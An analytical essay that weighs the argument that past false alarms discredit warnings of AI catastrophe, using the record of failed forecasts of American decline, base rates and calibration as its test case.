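# What the failed predictions of American decline say about warnings of AI catastrophe

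## The argument from past false alarms

Researchers and philosophers have warned for years that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity. Critics usually reply that people have predicted many catastrophes before, most of which never happened, so the new prediction deserves little belief. In September 2026 both the warning and the reply reached an unusually large audience.

On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and gave his reasons in a series of posts on X. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon and gives Hubinger's own estimate,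 a chance of more than 10 percent within the next decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In a follow-up that NDTV (2026) quoted, he called the risk from present models low and said he feared what would come once AI systems improve themselves.

Coxon's claims were familiar. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four similar resignations or mass statements since 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, had put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, pointed to a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance to extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the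 question was about losing control of AI. But Coxon's post reached far more people than earlier warnings had. It passed 100 million views within days, while a very similar post that Jan Leike wrote on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg suggests that part of this may be explained by a cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep meeting it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the view count is not evidence for or against Coxon's claims.

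Some critics suspected marketing. Coxon answered in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that nobody had explained with any sophistication how a superintelligence with a motive to kill would manage to kill every human being. The Issues & Insights editorial *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) compared Coxon's sentence to old predictions of famine and climate disaster. The political scientist John Mueller made a similar comparison at greater length in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), placing the 10 percent figure at the end of a line of fears that begins just after the First World War.

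### The argument in premises

The plainest version is three years older than the dispute. Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, was answering an open letter that asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. After naming four forecasters whose catastrophes had not come, he concluded that people should take fears about AI "with a grain of salt". Set out in steps, the reasoning is this:

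1. Most past warnings of catastrophe were false alarms, meaning that the predicted event did not happen in the stated time.
2. The warning about AI is a warning of the same kind.
3. How earlier warnings of a kind turned out is a good guide to how the next one will turn out.
4. Therefore the warning about AI deserves little belief.

This argument is a track-record test, which uses the accuracy of earlier forecasts from the same person, group or kind to assess a new one. Anyone who accepts all three premises should accept the conclusion, so the dispute is about the premises.

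Premise 1 requires a count of how often past warnings failed, but the critics only list failures. Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, has collected cases where people worried too little: tobacco, lead in gasoline, and the painkiller OxyContin. He argues that to use the failures as a rule of thumb, a critic would have to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers, and he doubts that anyone has done so or could. He also asks how the examples were chosen. If a critic went looking for failed warnings, finding one shows only that at least one exists, which readers already knew. An unbiased survey of past warnings would be better evidence. Bailey's four forecasters are not such a survey, and he does not present them as one.

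Premise 3 has its own problem. Bailey opens with the claim that human beings are "terrible at foresight". If that is true of everyone, it undermines forecasts that AI will turn out fine as much as forecasts that it will not, and the reader is left uncertain. The record is reassuring only if past forecasts erred mainly toward too much alarm. Bailey claims they did in his next words, "especially apocalyptic foresight", and supports the claim with the four examples.

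Critics also differ about whose record they mean, and some mean an individual forecaster's. The anonymous website *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) lists some people more than once. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, appears for a 1958 forecast, made with Allen Newell, that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, and for a 1965 forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two failed forecasts on the same subject are a fair reason to discount a third from the same person. But the failed forecasts have to be by the person now giving the warning, and Mueller's list, for one, contains no forecast by Coxon or Hubinger.

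A group's record is easier to assemble, but it is hard to decide who belongs to the group. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, says of people who work in AI in general that "most of their predictions have been wrong", and thinks that working in the industry makes them even less reliable. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, widens the group to technology leaders and includes Bill Gates's 2004 promise to be rid of spam within two years. A software executive's boast about spam is evidence about executives' promises, but it has little bearing on a safety researcher's warning about his own employer's product. Newport gives a closer match in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He remembers hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway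 self-improvement. Both the speaker and the claim are the kind needed here, but this is a single anecdote about someone Newport does not name.

Bailey, Mueller and Issues & Insights don't need any facts about Coxon, because they target predictions of catastrophe in general, whoever makes them. This gives them the longest record to draw on, but it also makes them rely most on premise 2. A biologist forecasting famine in 1968 and an engineer forecasting the behavior of superintelligent machines are both raising an alarm, but they may have little else in common.

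### Why American decline is a useful test

Declinism is the belief that American power is waning relative to that of other states. Its history lets readers examine a whole class of predictions without their opinion of AI getting in the way. In *Understanding America's Contested Primacy*, Edelman (2010) counts seven waves since the late 1940s, each a period of some years in which predictions of American decline were widespread. The habit may be older. Arthur Herman recalled in The Wilson Quarterly (2009) that, while researching a book on the idea of decline, he discovered how often experts had made virtually the same predictions before.

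Predictions of American decline appear in best-selling books and government reports, and some specify dates. In 2008 the National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments for the US government, forecast that the world would have several great powers by 2025.

Declinism is useful here mainly because its opponents have already argued over what to conclude from its failed predictions. Samuel Huntington, the political scientist who listed the waves of declinism in the late 1980s, rejected the thesis of decline but still thought the fears were worth taking seriously. Phenomenal World (2026) sums up his attitude by remarking that even a hypochondriac might benefit from regular visits to the doctor.

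The two later writers who matter most are Eric Edelman and Aaron Friedberg. Edelman, a career diplomat, was Under Secretary of Defense for Policy from 2005 to January 2009. His report for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense research institute, defends American primacy, the country's position as the world's most powerful state. Friedberg, a scholar of international politics who had written a book on Britain's relative decline, covered much of the same ground a year earlier in *Same Old Songs* (2009), published in The American Interest. He had taken part in the debate of the 1980s, and Edelman cites him on what the declinists' past errors imply.

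Both men were writing about American power, so nothing about AI follows from their conclusions. Relative decline, a fall in a country's share of world power or output, happens by degrees, so a prediction of it can be partly right, whereas human extinction either happens or does not. But people in both debates can make the same inference, from "they were wrong before" to a judgment about the present warning. Readers can examine that inference more calmly in a dispute about Japanese growth rates than in one about the end of the world.

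### Probability and a smoke detector

A hypothetical smoke detector can illustrate the terms that the argument needs. Suppose it has hung in the same kitchen for ten years and has sounded fifty times. Frying set it off forty-eight times, a dying battery once, and a fire in the wiring once. That was the only fire in the ten years.

Someone went to look each time the alarm sounded, so each sounding is like a *resolved forecast*, a forecast that anyone can score because its outcome is known. The fifty soundings form a *reference class*, the set of past cases with which the household compares a new one. The *base rate* is the share of those cases in which the event happened, here one in fifty, or 2 percent.

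The *prior* is the probability of a fire before anyone takes the alarm into account. With one fire in about 3,650 evenings, the prior for any evening is roughly 0.03 percent. When the detector sounds, the household's estimate should rise about seventyfold, from 0.03 percent to 2 percent. So a detector can be very informative even if 98 percent of its alarms are false.

The answer also depends on the reference class. If the alarm goes off at three in the morning with the stove cold, the household may prefer to compare it only with the two times it went off when nobody was cooking. One of those was a fire, so the base rate rises from 2 percent to 50 percent. The narrower class is more relevant, but two cases are too few to give a reliable rate. Arguments over premise 2 face the same trade-off, because the many cases in a broad class may not resemble the new one, and narrowing the class to those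 that do leaves hardly any.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so it can be assessed only for someone who states probabilities. Suppose one member of the household says "10 percent chance it's real" every time the alarm sounds. If that person were well calibrated, about five of fifty alarms would have been real fires. Only one was, so the estimate was too high. No one could have worked that out from the first alarm alone.

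Hubinger has given only one warning. Mueller jokes that if humanity is still here in ten years, the alarmists can claim to have been "90 percent right". One decade of survival could not, in fact, show that an estimate of 10 percent was mistaken. But this also weakens the argument from false alarms. An event with a 10 percent chance fails to happen nine times in ten, so a warning like Hubinger's, at or near that figure, will most likely become a false alarm even if the estimate is exactly right. Critics who count false alarms as errors have to distinguish forecasters who said a thing *would* happen from those who said it *could*. Bailey's first example, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, gave odds in 1963 of about three to one against human survival to the end of the century. Humanity's survival counts against him, but less than it would if he had been certain it would not survive.

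Ball makes a different complaint about the 10 percent, that it seems "plucked out of thin air". There are no past AI extinctions from which to calculate a base rate, so any such figure has to be a judgment. That does not make it meaningless, because people can score judgments of this kind once they know how enough of them turned out. Until then, the reasons behind the number matter more than the number, and Ball is right that interviewers should have asked Hubinger for them.

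### False, weak, or safe to ignore

Critics who cite the record tend to run together three different conclusions, and each needs its own support.

Calling the warning false means claiming that AI will not kill everyone. Marcus says roughly this about the years to 2030, arguing that the proposed mechanism is weak. A record of failed warnings cannot establish that claim. It can make the catastrophe look improbable if the reference class is a good one, but the fiftieth alarm could still be real after forty-nine false ones.

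If the warning is weak evidence, hearing it should change a listener's estimate only a little. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander describes getting this wrong himself. In 2024 he dismissed claims that President Biden was in mental decline, because the same accusation had seemed refuted in both 2020 and 2022. He still thinks he was broadly right about the Republican campaigners, who in his view repeated the charge at every election regardless of the facts. His mistake was to treat their unreliability as evidence that the accusation was false. A claim from a source with no credibility should leave the listener's estimate unchanged, and other evidence may then settle the question either way.

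Whether to ignore the warning depends on what is at stake and the effort of checking, as well as on the probability that the warning is right. At 2 percent the household should still get up and look, because the house is worth far more than the half minute it takes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Rock is Strong*, imagines a security guard who consults a rock with the words "there are no robbers" on it. The words are right 99.9 percent of the time, but the building's owner employs the guard for the other 0.1 percent, when there are robbers.

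Bailey goes from taking the warnings with a grain of salt to endorsing the view that "now is not the time to regulate A.I." within a single page. He opposes regulation now because developers learn by trial and error and nobody can design good rules for failures that have not yet appeared. That may be correct, but it is an argument about the harms of early action and how much it could achieve, and a longer list of failed prophecies would not strengthen it.

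## What the declinists predicted and what happened

Edelman's seven waves of declinism run from 1949 to the years after the 2008 financial crisis. Each followed a setback to American power or confidence, and most produced at least one forecast specific enough to check. The table below lists each wave with one forecast. Scholars of international politics call the world *unipolar* when one state is far stronger than all the others, *bipolar* when two are, and *multipolar* when three or more are roughly equal.

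| Wave | Trigger | A forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | Soviet atomic bomb, Communist victory in China | Edelman names none | The US lost its nuclear monopoly but remained the strongest power |
| Late 1950s | Sputnik, recession | Paul Samuelson: Soviet national income overtakes American by 1984 or 1997 | The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, still behind |
| Late 1960s | Vietnam War, run on the dollar | Henry Kissinger: the age of the superpowers is ending | Two superpowers until 1991, then one |
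| 1970s | Oil shocks, Soviet military buildup | Charles Kindleberger: the dollar is finished as international money | The dollar is still the leading reserve currency |
| Late 1980s | Deficits, 1987 stock market crash, Japan's success | Paul Kennedy: power spreads among five centers | The Soviet Union collapsed and Japan stagnated |
| Around 2000 | Globalization, European unification | Charles Kupchan: Europe becomes a counterweight to the US | Europe went on relying on American protection |
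| After 2003 | Iraq War, rise of China, 2008 crisis | National Intelligence Council: a multipolar world by 2025 | Wrong on most measures, but arguable |

### From the Soviet bomb to the financial crisis

Edelman describes a quarrel in Washington over who was to blame for the setbacks of 1949. He quotes no forecast from that year, so the first wave can't count as a failed prediction, but it does show that alarm could be useful to people in office. Phenomenal World's *Histories of Decline* (2026) says a New England congressman told Secretary of State Dean Acheson in March 1950 that the public would not accept rearmament without a crisis, and that Acheson should create one himself if Stalin did not.

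The fears of the late 1950s had a stronger basis in fact. On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union used a modified intercontinental missile to put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The United States was entering its worst recession since the 1930s, and output per person grew by little more than 1 percent a year during Eisenhower's presidency. But the declinists' claims went well beyond these facts. Some experts said the Soviets had thousands of intercontinental missiles, roughly a hundred times the CIA's estimate, which was itself too high.

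In the same period, Samuelson, one of the century's most eminent economists, forecast that Soviet national income might pass America's by 1984 and would surely do so by 1997, as the German journalist Josef Joffe recalls in The American Interest. The 1980 edition of Samuelson's textbook moved the later date to 2012.

In 1968 Communist forces launched the Tet Offensive, a surprise attack across South Vietnam. At the same time, confidence in the dollar fell so far that some European hotels and airlines reportedly refused to take it. Richard Nixon and his adviser Kissinger expected power to spread from two centers to five: the United States, the Soviet Union, Western Europe, Japan and China. Instead, the Cold War remained a contest between two superpowers for another twenty years.

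Kindleberger, an economist who studied how leading powers hold the world economy together, looked closer to being right for a time. The United States stopped linking the dollar to gold after 1971, and the oil embargo of 1973–74 brought years of inflation and slow growth. As the 1980s began, *Crisis Investing* and *The Coming Currency Collapse* were best sellers. The link to gold never returned, but foreign governments and banks kept using dollars.

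The best-known declinist book is still Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). Kennedy, a historian at Yale, drew on nearly five hundred years of history to argue that leading states suffer from "imperial overstretch". Such a state takes on commitments around the world and has to pay for the armed forces that protect them. Military spending diverts money from productive investment, so the state's economy grows more slowly than those of its rivals, and it becomes relatively less able to pay for the same commitments. Kennedy thought the United States had entered this pattern, with defense spending at 5 to 10 percent of output.

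Huntington doubted that military spending would cause American decline. Even at the height of Reagan's military buildup, defense took considerably less than 10 percent of American output. He thought consumption was the greater threat, since Americans consumed 78 percent of what they produced and the Japanese only 67 percent. Friedberg remarks in The American Interest that the Soviet Union's later collapse showed it was the superpower that was really overstretched.

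Kennedy's forecast was more cautious than its reputation. He expected the United States to remain stronger than any other single power, though by a smaller margin, and he advised its leaders to keep the erosion of its position slow and smooth. He thought America's loosely organized society gave it a better chance of adjusting than a rigid state would have. Others were blunter. Paul Tsongas, who sought the Democratic presidential nomination in 1992, declared that the Cold War was over and Japan had won. *The Coming War with Japan*, a 1991 book by George Friedman and Meredith LeBard, forecast an actual war around 2020. By then Japan's asset bubble had burst, its economy had stagnated for many years, and it was still an American ally.

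Around 2000 some writers saw Europe as the next rival to the United States. The political scientist Charles Kupchan, in *The End of the American Era* (2002), saw the European Union as a balance to American power, and Mark Leonard called his 2005 book *Why Europe Will Run the 21st Century*. Edelman replies that Europe never turned its wealth into comparable influence, because its governments disagreed about foreign policy and relied on American protection, which let them spend less on their own defense.

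The last wave on his list began when the American occupation of Iraq ran into a long insurgency. The economies of Brazil, Russia, India and China, which the Goldman Sachs economist Jim O'Neill had labeled the BRICs, were growing fast, and in 2008 the American financial system nearly failed. The political scientist Robert Pape wrote in 2009 that the unipolar world was coming to an end because the United States could no longer afford its strategy. Edelman considers *The Post-American World* (2008), by the journalist Fareed Zakaria, perhaps the most influential book of the wave. But Zakaria thought the United States was still in the strongest position and that no other country would replace it in the foreseeable future.

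### Five waves or seven

Others count the waves differently from Edelman. Huntington, writing in 1988, listed four earlier waves: the years after Sputnik, the end of the 1960s, the oil embargo of 1973, and the late 1970s. That made the debate over Kennedy's book the fifth. Edelman treats the pessimism of the early 1970s as an echo of the late 1960s and folds the oil embargo into the wave at the end of the decade. He also adds waves in 1949 and around 2000, which makes the wave after 2008 the seventh. Joffe starts with Sputnik, like Huntington, but counts only five waves by about 2012.

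The wave of declinism around 2000 is the most doubtful. Friedberg places worries about a uniting Europe in the gloom of the early 1990s, and remembers the end of that decade as the time when Americans finally grasped how powerful they were. Phenomenal World also finds no domestic politics of crisis in 1998, unlike in 1948, 1958, 1968, 1978 and 1988. Some authors did predict American decline in those years, but it is less clear that many Americans believed them.

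Whether declinists have been wrong seven times out of seven therefore depends on which historian is counting. The waves are also not independent tests, since Paul Kennedy contributed to two of them and Huntington noticed familiar themes returning in each. Huntington observed that the waves often came at the end of a presidential administration, while Edelman thinks they follow the ends of decades more closely. On either account, the timing of the alarm followed something other than the balance of power. John F. Kennedy in 1960 and Ronald Reagan in 1980 both campaigned on Soviet missile advantages that, according to Joffe, did not exist.

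Counting waves also hides how much the predictions within each wave differed. Some writers expected ruin, while others expected the United States to lose a few percentage points of its share of world output. Scoring them fairly requires separating at least four claims: that the country would collapse, that a rival would overtake it, that it would lose its primacy, and that it would decline relative to others.

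### Scoring the four claims

The United States did not collapse, but collapse was never the main declinist claim. Popular books about money predicted ruin around 1980, while Kennedy, Zakaria and the National Intelligence Council all expected the country to remain very strong. Critics who remember the declinists as prophets of collapse are judging them by a claim that the most serious of them did not make.

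Predictions that a rival would overtake the United States mostly failed. The Soviet Union and Japan never surpassed it in total output, and the European Union did not become a rival in power despite having an economy of continental size. China is the only challenger whose standing against the United States now depends on the measure used.

Forecasts that American primacy would end have a poor record too. In the early 1990s Kenneth Waltz, Christopher Layne and other realists argued that American dominance would be short because states naturally combine against whichever state is strongest. Layne conceded in 2009 that the United States still had a commanding lead over its nearest rivals, although he saw signs that the unipolar era was closing. According to Edelman, other states had not combined against the United States even after the invasion of Iraq gave them an obvious reason to try.

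The declinists were right that the United States had declined relative to other countries, but most of that decline had happened before they wrote. Huntington pointed out that the country produced 40 to 45 percent of the world's output just after the Second World War, when much of Europe and Asia lay in ruins. Its share had fallen to between 20 and 25 percent by the late 1960s and then stayed there. He added that American governments had wanted this result, because they had set out to revive the world economy.

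The size of the decline therefore depends heavily on the starting year. Nye (1988) put the American share of both world output and world military spending at between a third and two-fifths in the 1950s, and at a little over a fifth in 1988. But he found little decline in the share of output since the 1930s. In *Soft Power*, he reported that this share had averaged 23 percent since the mid-1970s, and concluded that the effects of the Second World War had worn off by then.

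Gallup puts the current American share of world output at roughly 26 percent, measured at market exchange rates. That is slightly higher than in the 1970s, when a declinist might have warned that it would keep falling. Most of the relative decline took place in the first two decades after the Second World War, before the oil shocks and the rise of Japan, and long before the rise of China.

### Would the world be multipolar by 2025?

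The National Intelligence Council published *Global Trends 2025* in November 2008. In the report's most quoted sentence, the Council predicted without hedging that by 2025 the international system "will be a global multipolar one". But in the excerpts in Resilience's *Global Trends 2025* (2008), the Council describes the study as an account of the factors likely to shape events more than a prediction, and it considers the United States likely to remain the single most powerful actor.

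The office that oversees American intelligence agencies combined the two ideas in a press release, projecting a "still-preeminent" United States at the top of a multipolar system (ODNI, 2008). Edelman complained that the Council had blurred the line between multipolarity and weaker American primacy. He had a point, because if several states are roughly equal, none of them is preeminent.

The press release also stated the forecast more confidently than the study did. According to the study, the dollar "could" become merely the first among equals in a group of currencies by 2025, but according to the press release, its role "will" shrink to that. The dollar kept its clear lead, so the press release's forecast was false, while the study had raised a possibility that did not come about. A tally of failed predictions can easily use the press release's version instead of the study's.

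Economic output at market exchange rates is the simplest measure for the main claim. Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026* uses International Monetary Fund projections of $123.6 trillion for world output and $31.8 trillion for American output. Statistics Times' *Projected World GDP Ranking* (2026), using the same projections, puts the American lead over China at $11.2 trillion. China's output is therefore about $20.6 trillion, or 17 percent of the world total. The five largest economies together account for a little over 55 percent, which leaves about 4 percent each for the third, fourth and fifth.

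That is much closer to a bipolar world than a multipolar one. In 2009, Friedberg forecast that China and the United States would stand well above everyone else, with America still significantly ahead. On this measure, his forecast has held up better than most from the last wave.

The result changes if the European Union counts as one power. Gallup gives it 18 percent of world output, compared with 26 percent for the United States and 17 percent for China, which looks fairly multipolar. But the Union does not have one army or one foreign policy, and the Council itself warned that it might be a "hobbled giant" by 2025. The Council can't reasonably count the Union as a great power to defend its forecast after doubting that it would become one.

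Military power is harder to sum up in one number. *Where Does American Strategy Go From Here?*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, describes American power as formidable economically, technologically and militarily, but adds that competitors are gaining ground and that the United States has difficulty turning military strength into victory. The country still has primacy if power means resources, but its position looks weaker if power means getting its way. By that second measure every other state also looks weaker, and none has replaced the United States as the leading power.

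The Council's central claim is best judged wrong about multipolarity in the ordinary sense and right that the American lead would narrow. The Council also clearly forecast that, if trends continued, China would have the second-largest economy by 2025 and be a leading military power, and both happened.

Four years before *Global Trends 2025*, the same Council had expected the United States to have advantages in 2020 that no other state could match. Edelman attributes the change in outlook to a mood soured by two difficult wars, the growth of the BRICs and a financial crisis, rather than to a large shift in the distribution of power. The earlier, more optimistic forecast proved more accurate.

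### Would China overtake the United States in 2027?

Goldman Sachs's predictions can be tested more precisely because its economists named years. In 2003 they projected that China's total output would pass America's around 2040. In March 2009, during the financial crisis, O'Neill brought the date forward to 2027. Investment Week's *Can China overtake the US as world's leading economy?* reported that he thought this could happen and that other experts disagreed.

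For that forecast to come true at market exchange rates, China's output would have to rise by more than half within about a year. The IMF projects growth of 4.16 percent for China and 2.10 percent for the United States in 2026. Starting from $20.6 trillion and $31.8 trillion, and with prices and exchange rates unchanged, the two economies would draw level after *n* years, where

(1.0416 / 1.0210)ⁿ = 31.8 / 20.6.

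That would take about 22 years, until the late 2040s. This projection is rough, since neither country's growth rate will stay constant for two decades, but it shows how far off the 2027 date is.

Professional forecasters have also pushed back the date when they expect China's economy to overtake America's. Goldman Sachs' *The Global Economy in 2075* puts it at around 2035, which Ji's *China GDP to surpass US around 2035, years later than previously expected* reported as a delay. Before the pandemic, Bloomberg's economists expected China to take the lead early in the 2030s and keep it. In Bloomberg News' *China Slowdown Means It May Never Overtake US Economy, Forecast Shows*, they expect China to move only slightly ahead in the mid-2040s and then fall behind again.

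Slower Chinese growth is only part of the explanation. Two decades after the first BRICs projections, Goldman economists wrote in VoxEU that China's output had come close to 80 percent of America's by 2022. The IMF figures for 2026 imply about 65 percent. China's real output grew faster than America's in the years between, but the ratio fell because American prices rose quickly while Chinese prices hardly moved, and because the yuan lost value against the dollar.

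Economists can remove those effects by measuring output at purchasing power parity, which values the same goods and services the same everywhere. A haircut in Chengdu counts for as much as a similar haircut in Chicago. By this measure, China has overtaken the United States and leads it by 11.7 trillion international dollars in 2026, according to Statistics Times. China's lead is slightly larger than America's lead at market exchange rates, and it is growing.

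The better method for judging power depends on what a country is buying. Market exchange rates show how much it can buy from the rest of the world, including oil, foreign technology and influence through loans. Purchasing power parity is more useful for what its government pays for at home, such as soldiers' wages and locally built ships. Output per person also matters. At market rates, China's is only about a sixth of America's, so its government has less to spare after providing for its population. O'Neill's date was wrong at market exchange rates, the measure he and most other forecasters were using, but a broader prediction that China would soon have the larger economy was right by purchasing power parity.

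### The optimists' errors

People who expected American strength to last also made bad forecasts. In 1998 the MIT economist Rudi Dornbusch wrote of the American boom that "this expansion will run forever". It ended in a recession in 2001. Around the same time, Alan Blinder and Janet Yellen, who had both served at the Federal Reserve, speculated about a future without US public debt. Gallup now puts the country's annual deficit at $1.8 trillion. Phenomenal World, which collects these examples, argues that the productivity gains of the 1990s were an anomaly that optimists mistook for a new normal.

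A larger error, overestimating American power, followed the quick defeat of the Taliban in Afghanistan in 2001. Even Paul Kennedy wrote in February 2002 that no disparity of power like the one between America and other countries had ever existed. Friedberg recalls that commentators looked for historical comparisons and found Britain and Rome too weak. In the summer of 2002, a White House official told the journalist Ron Suskind that the United States was now an empire and created its own realities. In May 2003, the columnist Max Boot urged Americans to accept the word "empire" and make theirs a successful one.

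Friedberg dates the peak of this confidence to May 1, 2003, when President Bush announced the end of major combat in Iraq. Within months the United States faced an insurgency it had not expected and did not know how to contain. The historian Niall Ferguson published a book called *Empire* in 2003 and an essay called "Empire Falls" in 2006. By the end of that year Charles Krauthammer, the columnist who coined the phrase "unipolar moment" in 1990, thought American power was past its high point.

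In Friedberg's view, the believers in empire had confused control over resources with control over outcomes. The United States had the largest economy and the strongest armed forces, but it could not necessarily make Iraqis accept a new political order. Leaders may be unwilling to use all their resources, and armies may lack the skill to use them well. Many declinists then made the reverse mistake. They treated failure in Iraq as proof that American resources were running out, when much of that failure came from decisions that later commanders partly corrected.

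The declinists' critics also made judgments that have not held up. Edelman wrote in 2010 that Russia's conventional forces posed only a limited threat to countries such as Ukraine and would matter less and less to the wider world. Russia began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Joffe wrote in the early 2010s that the United States exceeded China "by multiples" in output. US output is now only about one and a half times China's at market exchange rates.

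The history of declinism is mixed evidence on whether people who forecast disaster are worse forecasters than everyone else. People overestimated American power after a quick victory and underestimated it after a defeat, and the same person could make both mistakes within a few years. But the optimists did better on the most important question. They expected the United States to remain the strongest state, and it did through every wave of declinism on Edelman's list.

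### Wrong or only early

In June 2026 Phenomenal World asked whether the declinists will always be wrong or were "just early". Much of its evidence comes from industry. American manufacturing output more than doubled between 1975 and 2000, then fell slightly over the next 25 years. General Electric, founded in 1892, broke up in 2024. In the late 1990s the United States accounted for 35 percent of the world's high-tech production and Japan for 21 percent. In 2024 the historian Adam Tooze asked why anyone in high-end manufacturing would choose to be in the United States. Phenomenal World also points to recent military humiliations in the Persian Gulf, and doubts that American politics is still open enough, or the economy competitive enough, to produce the renewal Huntington expected.

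China's population is another reason to think this time may be different. A 2023 New Statesman article looking back at the 1980s debate compares it with the populations of the earlier challengers. The Soviet Union had only slightly more people than the United States, and Japan had half as many in 1988. China has about four times as many, so its economy can be larger than America's even if its people remain much poorer.

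Still, many of the old forecasts can't be defended as merely early. Samuelson's forecast that the Soviet economy would catch up can no longer come true, because the Soviet Union no longer exists. If China overtakes the United States in the 2040s, the forecast that Japan would do so in the 1990s will still have been wrong. A forecast with a date is wrong if the event hasn't happened by then, even if it happens later. A reader who sold all his dollars in 1980 because of *The Coming Currency Collapse* would gain nothing from a collapse in 2040.

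Of the declinists, Kennedy has the best claim to have been early rather than wrong. He gave no year, and his list of five powers included China. But it also included the Soviet Union and Japan, and his explanation fits the present only in part. He blamed military spending for depriving the economy of investment, while Phenomenal World attributes the crises at leading American manufacturers to the demands of shareholders. If China does pull clearly ahead, Kennedy will have been right about America's relative decline and about one of its challengers, but the change will have come decades after his book appeared and partly for reasons other than the one he gave.

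Almost any declinist who gives no date can claim to have been early. Huntington himself liked to quote a rhetorical question about which country could be immortal if Rome and Carthage fell. Hardly anyone thinks American primacy will last forever, so a prediction that it will end someday is almost certainly true but of little use to a government planning for the next ten years. Phenomenal World does not predict collapse either. It allows that the United States could keep deteriorating and remain the strongest of several powers, which is close to what Kennedy forecast in 1987.

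## What Edelman and Friedberg concluded from the record

Edelman and Friedberg agreed that the declinists might be right this time despite their past errors. Edelman wrote in his report that opponents of declinism no doubt felt surer of themselves because the declinists had been "consistently wrong". In the next sentence he credited Friedberg with the point that past errors do not make the present diagnosis mistaken, and he added that the declinists' arguments "need to be taken seriously". A common reading puts the two on opposite sides because it leaves out that second sentence. Edelman also repeated Friedberg's point in his executive summary as his own view, without naming Friedberg.

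Friedberg, who warned against relying on the declinists' record, was not a declinist either. Edelman sorts the opponents of declinism into schools and puts Friedberg among the "economic revivalists", who think declinists underrate how well an open market economy recovers. In 1989, during the debate over Kennedy's book, Friedberg accepted that the United States was in relative decline. But he denied that this forced it to give up its commitments abroad, or that the world was moving quickly toward real multipolarity, and his forecast turned out well.

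Edelman and Friedberg disagreed about where power was heading. In The American Interest, Friedberg expected something close to a bipolar order led by the United States and China. Edelman cited that forecast but applied it only to Asia. He thought the world as a whole would probably stay unipolar.

### Declinism as a persuasion

Edelman called declinism a "persuasion", a word he took from the historian Marvin Meyers. Meyers used it for a set of attitudes, beliefs and intended actions that is less systematic than an ideology and held with some emotional commitment. A declinist leans toward one interpretation of events before studying them, so a lost war, a stock market crash and a rival's fast growth all seem to confirm it.

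Polls that Edelman cites fit this description. In December 2009, after two difficult wars and a financial crisis, 61 percent of Americans agreed that their country was in decline, close to the 63 percent who had thought so in 1991, just before its most dominant decade. Opinion about the country's main rival changed much more. The share who expected China to be the dominant country in twenty years rose from 9 percent in 1997 to 39 percent in 2009.

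Edelman suspected that mood had also affected the National Intelligence Council's forecast of a multipolar world. According to the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *American Götterdämerung Is a Perennial Pundit's Game*, he told a Capitol Hill briefing that much of the Council's 2008 analysis was accurate. His report makes a better argument against the forecast by pointing to the Council's computer model, which combined output, defense spending, population and technology. Edelman thought the model's results showed only marginal shifts in power. If he was right, the Council forecast a larger shift than its own model supported.

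He also found that declinists reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Economic declinists such as Pape and O'Neill think a country's power depends on its production. Realists such as Waltz expect other states to combine against the strongest one. Critics of America's role abroad, from Noam Chomsky on the left to the libertarian Cato Institute, think this role harms the country at home. Other writers champion a particular challenger, such as Japan, Europe or China. Some declinists also want American power to shrink, and Edelman complains that many accounts mix the forecast with this wish.

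These differences make a simple count of declinist failures less informative. Waltz's mistake is evidence against his theory of how states respond to a dominant power, but it tells us very little about whether O'Neill's growth projections for China are sound.

### Comparing the rivals

A tendency to see decline doesn't show whether the United States is declining, so Edelman spent most of his report examining the rival powers one at a time: Europe, Japan, Brazil, Russia, India and China. He looked at several kinds of strength because projections that simply extended a country's economic growth had misled observers, especially about Japan.

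Using the record to criticize a forecasting method is more careful than counting waves of failed predictions. A forecaster who assumes that a boom will continue for thirty years is repeating a known mistake, whichever country the forecast is about and however good his own record is.

Edelman found that the most common weakness was population. Europe, Japan, Russia and China all had too few births and would struggle to absorb immigrants. In China, one child might have to support two parents and four grandparents. India had insurgencies in neighboring countries and a lasting rivalry with China. Brazil was the possible exception, since it had no hostile neighbors, but its economic and social problems made a global role unlikely.

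He weighed these against American advantages: distance from most of the world's conflicts, rich farmland, large reserves of coal and gas, and a birth rate close to replacement. He also cited a London School of Economics study that found American-owned companies in Britain used information technology better than other companies there.

Edelman summed up the comparison by asking "Whose problems would you rather have?" He thought a reasonable person would choose America's. He concluded that the United States would probably remain the strongest power, but with a smaller lead and more opposition from regional powers, a condition he called "contested primacy". He did not think this was guaranteed, because bad policy could waste the country's advantages, and he worried about budget deficits and weak teaching of science and mathematics.

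Edelman conceded that measures of national power are subjective and that countries rank differently depending on how the measures are weighted. He also believed that American leaders would hasten decline if they accepted the diagnosis, so he thought it useful for them to believe his conclusion. That does not make his conclusion wrong, but his argument needs the same scrutiny he gave the declinists'.

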